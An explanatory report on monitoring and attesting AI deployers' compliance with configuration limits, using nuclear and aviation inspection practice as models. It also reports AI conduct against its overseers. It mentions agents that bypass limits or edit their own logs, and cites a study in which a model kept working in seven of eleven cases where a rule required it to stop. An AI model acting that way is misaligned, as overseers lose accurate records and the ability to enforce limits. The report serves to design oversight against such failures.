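# Monitoring and attesting operator compliance with AI deployment configuration limits

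## What a deployment limit is and who must show that it is kept

A configuration limit is a condition on how an organisation may run an AI system. It may specify the model version, list the software tools the model can use, block access to most of the internet or require that a person make certain decisions. Regulators have reason to want such limits because a safety assessment covers a system in a particular configuration, and its results may not hold if that configuration changes.

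An operator can change what an AI system is able to do without changing the model. A large language model takes in text and produces text. If an insurance company gives its claims handlers access to one through a chat window and connects it to nothing else, the model can advise a handler on whether a policy covers a burst pipe, and the handler decides what to do with the advice. The company can then connect the same model to its claims database and payment service, and add a program that returns the result of each action to the model and prompts it for the next one. The model now works as an agent that can open the claim file, request a photograph from the customer and send the payment.

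Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a classification of ways to govern AI models in use, makes the general point that a model of modest ability becomes a powerful agent inside such a loop, and that the capability lies in the surrounding software as much as in the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), which examines how AI companies use their own models in-house, similarly counts prompts and retrieval databases (stores of documents the system can search) as parts of an AI system, because they strongly influence what it can do. It adds that the version a developer runs internally may have different safeguards and permissions from the version it offers to customers.

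The deployment configuration is everything around a model that determines what it can do in use. The table shows its eight main parts for an invented insurer that uses one model in two ways, as an adviser to its staff and as an agent that settles household claims.

| Part of the configuration | Text-only adviser | Claims-handling agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | One named, dated version | The same version |
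| Instructions | Explain policy wording to staff | Settle household claims under the insurer's rules |
| Tools | None | Claims database, customer e-mail, payment service |
| Permissions | None | Read household claim files; pay up to €1,000 per claim unaided |
| Network access | None | The addresses of those three tools and no others |
| Memory | Cleared after each conversation | Notes kept until the claim closes |
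| Step budget | One reply per question | 40 actions per claim |
| Human approvals | A handler takes every decision | A handler approves larger payments and all refusals |

The parts of a configuration interact, so a regulator would do better to assess whole configurations than individual parts. If the insurer wrote its €1,000 cap per payment instead of per claim, a budget of 40 actions could let the agent pay out €40,000 on a single burst pipe. The e-mail tool is harmless on its own, but an agent that can also read the database could use it to send customers' files to outsiders. The approved configuration is the set of configurations that the safety assessment covered and the regulator accepted. It is a set because some changes are safe to allow in advance. For example, the insurer could lower its cap to €500 without asking anyone.

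### Provider, deployer and regulator

Three parties matter here. The provider develops the model or serves it through an API, a channel through which a customer's software sends requests to a model on the provider's machines. The deployer runs the AI system for its own purposes, as the insurer does. The regulator sets or accepts the limits and has to satisfy itself that the deployer keeps them. A single company can be both provider and deployer. Stix and colleagues study this case, which they call internal deployment, where a developer makes a system available only within its own organisation.

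No single party has all the information needed to check the limits. When the insurer's software sends a request, the provider can see which model version answered and what instructions and tool descriptions came with the request. It cannot tell whether a handler looked at a payment before approving it, or whether the payment service enforces the cap. The insurer can find out both, and it also controls most of the settings in the table. The regulator initially has neither the provider's information nor the insurer's. The deployer is therefore the most natural party to show that a limit holds, and the provider may be able to corroborate its evidence.

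### Enforcing, recording, proving and checking

The word "compliance" often covers four different jobs. Take the rule that the agent may pay no more than €1,000 on a claim without a handler's approval. Enforcing the rule means making a breach impossible, or at least difficult, for example by having the payment service reject any larger transfer that lacks an approval. Recording means logging the time and amount of each payment and the name of anyone who approved it. Because the insurer wrote that record, somebody also has to prove that it is true, with evidence that nobody altered or left out entries and that the software in operation was the software on file. Checking from outside means that the regulator, or an auditor on its behalf, tests the record against something the insurer does not control, such as the bank's list of transfers.

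Doing one of these jobs well does not ensure that the others are done. A payment service can block every excessive transfer and keep no record for an inspector to check. A faultless log may record a breach. Cryptographic proof that the approved software was running on Monday does not stop an engineer from replacing it on Tuesday.

Ansari also separates these functions, sorting twenty mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement. The outside check deserves its own category, because a regulator may have to do it without any access to the insurer's machines.

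In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) propose software that would automatically test AI systems against the law. They set three conditions on the information used in such a test. It must cover every aspect of the system that bears on compliance, describe the system as it is at that moment, and be verifiable by the tester if it comes from a source the tester has no grounds to trust. A payment log that ignores the e-mail tool would fail the first condition, and last month's settings file would fail the second. Marino and Lane regard a mistaken finding of compliance as an especially serious error because nobody then repairs the fault. They describe verification without direct access to the thing being verified as an open problem, though researchers are exploring several methods.

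### Cooperative, careless and evasive deployers

How much of this apparatus a regulator needs depends on the deployer. Marino and Lane give two reasons for verifying information from outside parties: to catch errors and to guard against attacks. Similarly, some deployers make mistakes, some act maliciously, and others do neither.

A cooperative deployer wants to keep its limits and reports honestly. It mostly needs limits it can understand and controls that work. If the insurer is cooperative, a regulator may require only a signed declaration from a responsible manager, backed by the insurer's own tests.

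A careless deployer accepts the limits and then loses track of them. For example, an engineer might give the agent a web-search tool during a storm, when claims are piling up, and forget to remove it. Or the insurer's software might be set to use the provider's "latest" model instead of a dated version, so that a different model starts settling claims when the provider updates it. The manager who signs the declaration believes it is true, so the signature is very little evidence that the limits were kept. A simple automatic comparison of the running settings with the approved ones would catch both mistakes within the hour.

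An evasive deployer knows that it is in breach and hides it. The insurer might raise the cap to €5,000 to save on staff and edit the log to match, or send claims that would reveal the breach through a second copy of the agent that keeps no log. The automatic comparison would not reliably catch this, because the insurer runs it and can point it at the copy that appears compliant. The regulator needs evidence that the insurer cannot fake, such as an independent record held by the provider or the bank, or a record signed by the hardware of which software it loaded.

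Ansari's ratings depend heavily on this distinction. Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms use technology that at least one major commercial provider already has in production. But they are ready only for a cooperative deployer and users of low to medium capability, and none of the twenty is rated adequate against a deployer with a state's resources. The threats Ansari lists from a hostile deployer include lying about which model is running and subverting the hardware's signed statements. The ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second rater rescored seven of the mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step more pessimistic on the other two. The ratings also measure whether the underlying technology exists, which is a lower bar than whether a regulator could rely on it. An insurer that cheats to save on wages falls somewhere between a cooperative deployer and one with a state's resources,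 and for most regulators the practical difficulty is with deployers in that range.

A regulator seldom knows in advance whether a deployer is cooperative, careless or evasive, and a firm can change. The insurer may be cooperative at its head office but careless in a branch, and may become evasive after a bad quarter. An AI agent can also get around a limit on its own, putting even an honest deployer in breach without its knowledge. Designing every measure for evasive firms makes honest ones pay for hardware and audits they don't need, but if the regulator assumes cooperation, it learns of breaches by careless or evasive firms only after they become public.

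### The law in December 2026

Much of the existing law on advanced AI regulates the trained model. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ansari compares this threshold with its American and British counterparts and finds that none imposes any duty based on the computing a model does in use.

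The existing duty closest to a configuration limit is in Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to use them according to the provider's instructions. If the instructions specify a model version or which decisions require human involvement, following them amounts to keeping a configuration limit. But a vague instruction such as "Use with appropriate human oversight" would barely constrain the insurer.

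The duty does not apply yet. It belongs to Section 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which was due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed that section to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I, such as medical devices. According to its recitals, the section was postponed because the technical standards and the national supervisory authorities were late. The new dates cover deployers as well as providers, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). The postponement entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

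The recitals give older systems further relief. If a high-risk system of a given type and model was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, more units of it may go into service without additional obligations, as long as the design does not change significantly. The recitals do not settle whether giving an agent a new tool or a longer step budget counts as such a change.

There are two more gaps in the invented insurer's case. First, Annex III's entry on insurance concerns risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover, so an agent that settles household claims probably falls outside Article 26. Second, under the Act, whoever develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name is its provider. An insurer that builds its own agent around a purchased model may therefore count as the agent's provider, and would then be following instructions it wrote itself. All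 deployers already have a duty to support the AI literacy of their staff, but this duty does not limit configuration.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three US federal proposals, none of which was law as of 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. All three mainly target companies that build frontier models, the most capable ones, but they differ in how far they cover a model once it is in use.

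Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least far-reaching. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July 2026 version defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Buying access to such a model does not make an insurer a frontier developer. The policy publication Policy Gradients reads that version as generally leaving AI's deployment and use to the states. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) reports that an earlier draft, apparently the bill's forerunner, also left most deployers outside its direct scope. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues call the revision the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

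Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, would require developers to obtain approval before they release an advanced model. This approval would be a true licence, but only for the model. Hashim and colleagues describe no requirement for the insurer to seek fresh approval when it connects an approved model to its payment service.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, comes closest to regulating configurations. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment, so it would cover providers that deploy their own models. It would also let the government's AI standards centre, CAISI, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which would in effect be a configuration limit for a developer's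 own research agents. The Act would affect the insurer indirectly, by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties and so giving them a reason to care which tools their customers connect. Most of the measures would start only after 18 months. Jacobs describes the proposal in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) as a floor on which states may build, so states could still set stricter rules for deployers.

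The federal government already operates something like a licensing system for models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it "de facto" licensing and notes that the administration had not published the framework behind it, so even the range of models it covers was unclear. None of these laws, bills and practices gives a deployer permission to run only one stated configuration. Nuclear plant operators and airlines have worked under such permissions for decades.

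## How nuclear plants and airlines show that they keep within limits

Nuclear plants and airlines do most of the checking themselves, testing their own equipment on a schedule the regulator has accepted and keeping the results. Government inspectors watch some of the tests, read some of the records and, in aviation, examine some aircraft without warning.

### From the safety analysis to a shutdown

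The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, includes technical specifications in each licence. These list the limits within which the plant must run, the tests that show whether it is within them, and the steps the operator must take if it is not. A federal rule dating from 1968, *Technical specifications* (Code of Federal Regulations, Title 10, section 50.36), requires licence applicants to propose specifications and summarise the reasons for them. The specifications must be derived from the safety analysis report, a study of how the plant would behave in normal running and in accidents.

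The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, illustrates the derivation with the pressure of the reactor's cooling water. If the safety analysis uses a maximum of 1,325 pounds per square inch, that becomes the limit. Similarly, if the safety assessment of the invented insurer's agent assumed that it could pay no more than €1,000 per claim on its own, that would become the cap, and the insurer would need a new assessment before raising it.

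The rule makes an exception for some of the oldest licences, which name no specifications. For these, the whole safety analysis report counts as the specifications. This binds the operator to every assumption in a long technical study but doesn't identify which ones its staff should test.

The specifications contain several kinds of limit. A safety limit protects the physical barriers that hold in radioactive material. If the plant exceeds one, the operator must shut the reactor down, notify the NRC and wait for its permission to restart. Automatic protective devices have their own settings, which the operator must choose so that the devices act before the plant reaches a safety limit.

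A limiting condition for operation is the lowest level of safety equipment performance at which a plant may run. The Code of Federal Regulations requires one for instruments that warn of damage to the boundary around the cooling water, for any starting condition assumed in the accident analysis, and for equipment that the analysis relies on to control an accident. It also requires one for anything else that operating experience or a numerical risk assessment has shown to be significant for public safety. A surveillance requirement is a test, calibration or inspection that the operator performs to show that the plant meets the limiting condition.

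Each plant originally wrote its own specifications. According to the training manual, both their contents and how plant staff and inspectors interpreted them varied greatly. In the 1970s the NRC began issuing standard specifications for each family of reactors. The emergency power rules in the NRC's *Westinghouse STS*, the current set for one family, show how the parts fit together.

The limiting condition requires the plant to have two working connections to the outside grid and two working diesel generators whenever the reactor is running or still hot. The diesels supply safety equipment if the grid fails. The main surveillance requirement is a test every 31 days, in which the operator starts each diesel from standby and confirms that it settles between 3,740 and 4,580 volts and between 58.8 and 61.2 hertz. Individual plants can replace these default numbers with their own, and plants with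 an approved risk programme can calculate different test intervals and repair times.

If one diesel generator fails the test, the operator must check the grid connections within an hour and every eight hours after that. Within 24 hours, it must rule out the same fault in the other diesel, either by working out the cause or by starting that diesel too. It must get the failed diesel working again within 72 hours. Otherwise, it has six hours to shut the reactor down and twelve to bring it to a cooler state. If both diesels are out of action, the operator has two hours to restore one of them. When the specifications list no action for a situation, a general rule requires the operator to begin to act within an hour and have the reactor shut down within seven.

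Because the specifications fix the response in advance, plant staff don't have to debate whether one broken diesel generator is serious. The insurer's limits could work the same way. The limiting condition might be that the payment service rejects any unapproved transfer that would take a claim above €1,000. The surveillance requirement would be to test the control with an unapproved transfer of €1,001. If the transfer went through, the required action would be to restrict the agent to drafting payments, which handlers would send, until engineers had repaired the control.

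### Late and missed checks

A plant cannot always run a test on the day it falls due. Under the NRC's interval rule, a test is on time if the operator performs it within 1.25 times the stated interval, counted from the previous test. The 31-day diesel test may therefore take place up to 38.75 days after the last one.

| Test of the diesel generators | Stated interval | Latest time under the 1.25 rule |
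|---|---|---|
| Start from standby and settle at the right voltage and frequency | 31 days | 38.75 days |
| Reach minimum voltage and frequency within 10 seconds | 184 days | 230 days |
| Start automatically on a simulated loss of grid power | 18 months | 22.5 months |
| Start both generators at the same time | 10 years | 12.5 years |

The extension does not apply to one-off checks, such as a test due within 12 hours of the reactor reaching a quarter of full power. For repeated tests, each interval starts at the previous test, so an operator that always took the full extension would start each diesel nine or ten times a year instead of about twelve. The rule's arithmetic does not prevent this, but according to the NRC's training manual, the extension is for unforeseen circumstances, not convenience.

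The plant must also meet its limiting conditions between tests. If a diesel generator is found broken the day after a successful test start, the plant no longer meets its limiting condition, and the repair deadlines run from the moment of discovery.

When an operator misses a test, nobody knows whether the equipment works. The specifications used to treat the equipment as broken, so an operator that discovered an overdue test could have to shut down a plant that probably had nothing wrong with it. The NRC's *Sections 3.0 and 4.0 of the Standard Technical Specifications (STS)* (1987), a letter to operators, offered them up to 24 hours to perform the test. The NRC staff argued that it was "overly conservative" to presume a fault, since the vast majority of tests show that the equipment works.

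In 2001 the NRC invited operators to apply for a longer grace period for overdue tests (Federal Register, 2001). The limit had been 24 hours or the test interval, whichever was shorter, and the new version allows the longer of the two. An operator that discovers that a 31-day test is overdue can now have up to 31 more days from the discovery, although the NRC expects it to perform the test at the first reasonable opportunity. If the delay will exceed 24 hours, the operator must evaluate and manage the added risk.

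*Calvert Cliffs Nuclear Power Plant, Unit Nos. 1 and 2* (Skay, 2002) approved the change for a plant in Maryland and gave the NRC's reasons. NRC staff had chosen the 24-hour delay in 1987 by engineering judgement, because they lacked the tools to set a suitable delay for each case. By 2002 every operator had a programme for assessing the risk of maintenance work, and could use it for late tests too. Rushing a missed test can also be riskier than delaying it, for instance if the operator has to change the state of the plant to carry it out. Finally, missed tests were a very small fraction of all tests.

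The risk of a delay follows from a short formula. Suppose that a standby machine fails at a constant rate λ, from causes such as dirt or corrosion, and that only a test reveals the failure. Just after a test, the chance that the machine has failed unnoticed is close to zero. It then rises to about λT just before the next test, where T is the interval between tests. The average over the interval is half of that:

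q = ½ × λ × T

If a diesel failed on average once in 1,000 days and was tested every 31 days, it would be out of action about 1.6% of the time. Stretching one interval to 62 days would raise the average for that period to 3.1%. The increase is worse if the missed test covers both diesels, because the same dirt or corrosion may have disabled both. The NRC staff did not calculate an overall figure for the rule change, but they judged that the yearly increase in risk would be small as long as missed tests stayed rare and operators managed the delays sensibly.

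That judgement depends on the misses being accidental. If an operator skipped the tests it expected to fail, its overdue equipment would be the least likely to work. The NRC therefore grants the delay only where the equipment can reasonably be expected to pass, and it does not let operators use the delay as a convenient way to lengthen the interval between tests. A missed test handled under the rule is not a violation, according to the Federal Register notice, but the operator must enter it in its corrective action programme, the plant's list of problems to investigate and fix. NRC inspectors can then see whether the number of missed tests is growing.

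### What the inspectors check

For this work, inspectors follow the NRC's *Testing and Maintenance of Equipment Important to Risk* (2026), Inspection Procedure 71111.24, which took effect on 1 July 2026. At most sites they must examine 30 to 35 tests a year, a mix of surveillance and post-maintenance tests. The wider testing group, which adds some tests of pumps, valves and leak detection, has a budget of 34 to 47 samples and 181 to 207 hours per site, or about five hours per sample. Units 3 and 4 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which have a newer design, have a minimum of 13 surveillance and post-maintenance samples and a group budget of 76 to 84 hours.

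This is a small share of what the operator does. Monthly start tests on two diesels alone add up to about 24 a year. Inspectors therefore choose their samples by risk, favouring equipment that has had recent problems, has just been repaired or would matter most if it failed. During a refuelling shutdown, they concentrate on the large tests that the plant can rarely perform.

For each sample, the inspectors watch the test or review its data, focusing largely on whether the test could have revealed a fault. They compare the pass mark with the plant's design documents and check that the test conditions were as close as practical to those of a real accident. They verify that the measuring instruments were in calibration, that the staff were properly trained, and that someone returned the equipment to its working position afterwards. They also compare the latest result with several earlier ones,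 because a pump can pass every test while getting steadily worse.

If a measuring instrument fails a calibration check, inspectors ask whether the operator has reviewed every test that relied on it. A deployer that discovered a fault in its monitoring script would similarly need to review its past compliance reports.

Inspectors also look for unacceptable preconditioning, which means adjusting equipment before or during a test in a way that makes it pass. The NRC's *Maintenance* (1998), a guidance document for inspectors, explains that a surveillance test is meant to find out whether equipment that has stood idle for a month would have worked if an accident had happened that day. If a technician cleans and oils the equipment first, the test can't show whether it would have worked without that. The NRC therefore expects an as-found check, which tests the equipment in the condition in which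 it was standing.

The guidance takes its examples from real inspections. One plant lubricated the stems of four valves before timing how fast they moved. Another had written procedures that told technicians to inspect, clean and lubricate circuit breakers before a test that was supposed to measure them as found. In a third case, a single switch opened two valves together, and the staff always timed valve A first. Valve B had therefore already moved once before they timed it, so the test might never have caught it sticking on its first movement. The NRC cited violations in all three cases. In the third, the order of the steps could hide a fault even if nobody intended to cheat.

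Some preparation before a test is acceptable. The standard specifications let operators oil a diesel engine before starting it, because a dry start could damage it. An operator may also release trapped gas from a pump before a test if it has shown that the amount of gas would not have stopped the pump from working. If too much gas comes out, the operator must assess whether the pump would have worked with the gas still in it. Inspectors ask whether the equipment would have failed without the preparation, whether the preparation hides the condition the equipment was in beforehand, and whether staff do it routinely just before tests or only to suit the schedule.

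If the insurer restarted its agent from the approved settings file an hour before each inspection, it would be preconditioning the agent. The inspector would find the approved model version and tools in place but would not learn whether the agent had been using them during the previous month.

### Falsified rounds

A schedule of checks is of little use if staff record checks they never made. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 92-30* (1992) describes how one such case was discovered. On 1 March 1992, a shift superintendent at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire was reviewing the operations staff's performance. An auxiliary operator had written "SAT", for satisfactory, against various areas he was supposed to have inspected. The superintendent compared those entries with the security department's computer records of key-card use at doors. For some of the areas, there was no record that the operator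 had gone in.

Seabrook's owner appointed a team to review older records. The team found more discrepancies, some involving violations of the technical specifications and some involving NRC-licensed operators. Random checks at Haddam Neck had found no discrepancies by the time of the notice, but checks at Millstone found that several equipment operators had not completed rounds they had logged. Oyster Creek found false entries through random comparisons of door records with rounds that were already under way. At Vogtle, two technicians departed from the test procedure for part of the system that automatically shuts down the reactor, then made up data for the calibration sheet. Door records would not necessarily reveal that kind of falsification, because a technician can enter the right room and still make up the data.

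The NRC (1993) reported that follow-up inspections found at least one mismatch between door records and written logs at 30 or more plant sites. A mismatch does not prove fraud, and some of the causes were more ordinary. Some staff did not clearly understand what their signature on a log sheet meant. Others made a careful first tour of the shift and a much more casual second one. At one plant, managers discovered that nobody could reasonably have completed the required rounds in the time allowed. If a regulator requires more checks than an AI deployer's staff can carry out, it should expect some of the records to be false.

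The NRC imposed no civil penalties in these cases. It explained that the operators had found the violations themselves or through audits prompted by its notice, had corrected the weaknesses and had disciplined the people involved. This leniency gave operators a reason to look for false records and report them, but it also weakened the deterrent for the companies.

The door computer worked as a check because the auxiliary operator did not write its records and probably was not thinking about them when he filled in his log. An honest employer could use those records to catch a dishonest employee. But the plant owned the computer, so the records would have been much less use to the NRC against an employer willing to edit both sets. Similarly, comparing the agent's log with the payment system's log at the insurer would reveal carelessness by staff but not evasion by the insurer itself.

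### How airlines do it

The airline equivalent of technical specifications is the operations specifications, in which an aviation authority sets out what a particular airline may do and on what conditions. In the United States, section 119.49 of Title 14 of the federal regulations lists what they must contain. For a scheduled airline, this includes the type, registration and serial number of each aircraft it may use, the airports it may serve, the kinds of operation it may conduct, and its authorised routes and areas. It also includes the time limits for inspecting and overhauling the aircraft, or the standards for setting those limits, and any exemptions the authority has granted.

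An airline's list of aircraft is closer to an approved AI configuration than anything in the nuclear rules, because it ties named machines to named uses. An airline cannot put an unlisted aircraft into service, even if it is identical to a listed one. If the insurer had a similar list, running a second, unlogged copy of its agent would be a breach, even if the copy had the right settings and never overpaid a claim.

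Section 121.373 also requires an airline to continually analyse whether its inspection and maintenance programmes work, and to correct any deficiencies. For instance, if the same hydraulic leak keeps returning after repairs, the airline must find out why the repairs do not hold, even if each mechanic's paperwork is in order. The duty applies even when another company does the maintenance. If the authority finds the programmes inadequate, it can require the airline to change them.

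The simplest American schedule is in section 91.409, which mainly concerns small aircraft. Large airliners follow a continuous maintenance programme instead. Under section 91.409, an aircraft needs an inspection every 12 months. If it carries passengers for hire, or if an instructor provides it for paid flying lessons, it also needs one every 100 hours of use, so busy aircraft are inspected more often. The pilot may exceed the 100-hour limit by up to 10 hours to reach a place that can do the inspection, but the extra hours count towards the next 100, so an aircraft inspected at 108 hours is due again after another 92. The nuclear 1.25 rule has no such deduction, so a nuclear operator's tests could gradually drift later.

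European authorities also carry out ramp inspections, in which inspectors board an aircraft between flights, usually unannounced. They work through a checklist covering documents, crew licences, cargo and the visible condition of the aircraft. An inspector from one country can examine the aircraft of an airline based in another without access to the airline's offices or computer systems. The airline does not know which flight the inspector will choose, so it has little chance to prepare that aircraft in advance.

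*2025 Ramp Inspection data* (2026), from the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, shows that authorities in 48 states made 10,683 ramp inspections at 346 airports in 2025. The inspections covered 6,804 aircraft and 1,229 operators, an average of between eight and nine inspections per operator. Inspectors checked about 44 items per inspection on average and recorded 9,844 findings, or roughly one for every 48 items examined. Of these findings, 4,754 were in category 1 (minor), 3,048 were in category 2 (significant) and 2,042, about a fifth, were in category 3 (major), the most serious category.

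These figures do not measure how many aircraft in the whole fleet have defects, because authorities direct some inspections at operators or aircraft they already have safety concerns about and make others without any suspicion. They do show some of what operators miss. According to OPSGROUP, an organisation for people who work in flight operations, many of the most common problems in the 2025 data were routine ones that the operator could have caught before the inspector arrived. One recurrent significant finding was a defect that the operator had not properly identified, assessed or monitored. These airlines have maintenance programmes and records, but an outside inspector with a checklist can still find problems during a short stop.

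### Where the comparison with AI weakens

Diesels and aircraft mostly deteriorate slowly, and a broken diesel stays broken until somebody repairs it, so even a monthly test will eventually find the fault. But an AI system's configuration can change and change back within seconds. An engineer at the insurer could give the agent a web-search tool on Monday morning and remove it that afternoon, and an as-found check on Tuesday would find the approved settings. The formula for standby equipment doesn't apply here, because it assumes a constant failure rate and faults that last until the next test. To rule out a brief breach, the regulator would need evidence that covers the time between checks, such as a record of every change.

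Starting a diesel generator for a test takes staff, fuel and planning, whereas software can compare an agent's settings automatically every few minutes at almost no cost. This check only reads the settings, so it doesn't change the agent. The agent's behaviour is harder to test than a generator's, because a model may respond differently to a claim that looks artificial, while a generator runs in a test much as it would in a blackout.

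The nuclear grace period is also hard to apply to AI. The NRC could cite a long record of equipment passing its tests, but AI regulators do not yet have a comparable record. The NRC also had to weigh the danger of leaving a diesel generator untested against that of disturbing a running reactor. Pausing the insurer's agent would delay some payments, but handlers could take over its claims. The case for letting the agent keep running after a missed check is therefore weaker, though it would be stronger for a system that helps run a hospital or a power grid.

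There are also far more deployers than reactors. The United States has only a few dozen nuclear sites, so the NRC can spend about 200 hours a year on testing at each one. Any company with an internet connection and a credit card can deploy an AI agent, and a regulator that gave every deployer the same attention would need a huge number of inspectors. Ramp inspections are a more realistic model for covering so many deployers, since they spread short visits over more than a thousand operators. But an aircraft has to land at an airport, where an inspector can wait for it, while the insurer's agent may run on rented computers in another country, and the regulator may not know that it exists.

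The NRC moved from individual to standard specifications, and a similar approach could make it somewhat easier to set limits for large numbers of AI deployments. Many insurers will want an agent that reads claim files and makes small payments, for example, and a regulator could write one set of limits for all of these agents. However, reactors in one family share a basic design, while insurers' claims agents may use different models, tools and software, and an insurer may rebuild its agent within the year.

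The most awkward difference is that an AI agent often runs inside the same software that writes the log of its actions. At the nuclear plants, people recorded the diesel's test results, and the auxiliary operator at Seabrook did not control the computer that recorded the doors. A fault in the agent's software may cause the log to omit the actions that broke the limit. If the agent has permission to edit files where the log is stored, it could also alter the entries, whether by mistake or in pursuit of its task. The insurer could then unknowingly send the regulator a false record. Evidence about the agent therefore has to come at least partly from systems that the agent cannot change, such as the payment service that executes its transfers.

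## Writing limits so that compliance can be tested

Suppose a regulator approved the invented insurer's claims agent on condition that it run with "low autonomy". The insurer could say it complies, because a handler can stop the agent at any time. An inspector could reply that the agent sends payments without anyone approving them. Neither would be wrong, because the condition doesn't specify what to measure. To make it testable, the regulator has to replace "low autonomy" with things an inspector can look up, count or try out.

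### Judging autonomy from an agent's code

*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) divides autonomy into five attributes that a reviewer can score by reading an agent's source code, without running it. The attributes are the actions the agent can take, the environment it runs in, how freely its components can call one another, when it consults a person, and what records it leaves. Each has three levels. For agents built with AutoGen, an open-source toolkit, many of the levels correspond to settings. For example, one setting determines whether the agent consults a person after every step, only about when to stop, or never.

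Three researchers scored ten AutoGen applications. They put eight at the highest level for actions, meaning that the agent could run code and so do almost anything software can do, and rated seven as never consulting a person. The raters' overall agreement was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.67 on how components call one another but only 0.30 on actions, which a regulator would probably care about most. Developers can add custom tools and other software, so AutoGen's own settings don't determine what an agent can do. With only ten applications and three raters, these figures are rough, but they suggest that people will disagree about broad categories even when they share a scoring guide.

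The researchers also noted that their method couldn't determine whether an agent that asks for approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that asks only after trying several search tools. They suggest the answer may depend on which actions need approval. A regulator can avoid the question by naming those actions.

Code also changes quickly. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of 13 coding agents, tied its observations to exact versions because developers were still changing several of the agents. An inspector would also have to tie findings to an exact version, and then confirm that the insurer runs the version on file.

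Even the right version of the code doesn't contain the model's choices. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) point out in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that the model composes the details of each call while the agent runs, and that rules usually need to govern those details, such as the recipient, amount or record. Their company builds software that controls such calls, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the insurer's case supports it, since the same line of code can request a payment of €50 or €50,000.

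### The seven parts of a limit

A testable limit specifies a parameter, its permitted value, the point of measurement (where in the system the evidence arises) and a test method. It also sets a pass criterion, the interval at which the deployer repeats the test, and the action required if the test fails. Nuclear operators work with much the same elements, spread across their limiting conditions, surveillance requirements and required actions.

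One vague parameter can make a limit impossible to test. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv et al., 2026) describes CodeScribe, a coding system that repeatedly sends the model a request and carries out the tool calls in its reply, up to ten at a time. A limit of 40 "steps" could therefore mean 40 tool calls or as many as 400. The insurer's limit should count tool calls, including those the software refuses, over the whole life of a claim, so that restarting the agent doesn't reset the total.

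Pass criteria are easy to leave out. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, compares the documents that govern AI systems with aviation's software standards and cites "review outputs before accepting them" as an inadequate check, because it states neither the criteria nor what to do if an output fails them. The aviation standard DO-178C requires engineers to trace every software requirement forward to a test and back to the need behind it. Under that rule, a limit without a test would be a fault in the insurer's document, and so would a permitted tool without a stated purpose.

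The agent should not be the one to carry out the action a limit requires. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, studied projects, ranging from software to books, in which an AI model coordinated the work, checked for undeclared file changes and was supposed to stop whenever it found one. The model recorded such changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped after only four of those 11. By carrying on after the other seven, it in effect added an exception that the rule did not contain. Carrying on may often have been sensible, since most of the changes came from the researchers' own requests during the work or from the computer environment.

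The table sets out the insurer's limits in full. Since the earlier examples, the insurer has given its agent five tools instead of three, and it now requires a handler to approve payments above €2,000 instead of €1,000. The agent cannot run code, its tools can reach only three hosts (machines on a network), and it may make at most 40 tool calls per task (one claim). The insurer and all the values in the table are fictional.

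| Parameter | Permitted value | Point of measurement | Test method | Pass criterion | Interval | Required action on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | One named, dated version | Version name in each reply from the provider | Compare with the approved name | Every reply matches | Every reply | Stop the agent; handlers take over its claims |
| Tools | Five: read claim, look up policy, add note, e-mail customer, request payment | Tool definitions in each request to the model | Compare with the approved definitions | Exact match | Hourly | Remove the extra tool; review claims handled since the last pass |
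| Code execution | None | The agent's isolated environment | Try to run a harmless one-line program | The program does not run | Daily | Stop the agent |
| Network access | Three hosts: claims server, mail server, payment service | Firewall outside the agent's machine | Try the three hosts and a fourth address | Only the three connect | Daily | Disconnect the agent; search the firewall's records for other traffic |
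| Human approval | A handler approves any payment that takes a claim's total above €2,000 | Payment service | Match payments to approvals; attempt an unapproved payment of €2,001 | Every payment matches; the service rejects the attempt | Weekly | Let the agent draft payments only |
| Tool calls | At most 40 per claim | Software that passes calls to the tools | Count calls, including refused ones | No claim exceeds 40 | Daily | Pass the claim to a handler; accept no new claims until engineers fix the counter |
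| Quality of review | Handlers catch faulty payment requests | Approval screen | Insert 20 requests with known faults | Handlers refuse at least 16 | Monthly | Add a second reviewer; recheck the month's approvals |

The software that runs the agent also needs a connection to the model provider. The insurer lists this connection separately because the tools cannot use it.

Forty calls is probably a generous limit. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before intervention. Those steps may not exactly match the insurer's tool calls, but the regulator could still reasonably ask why a household claim needs forty.

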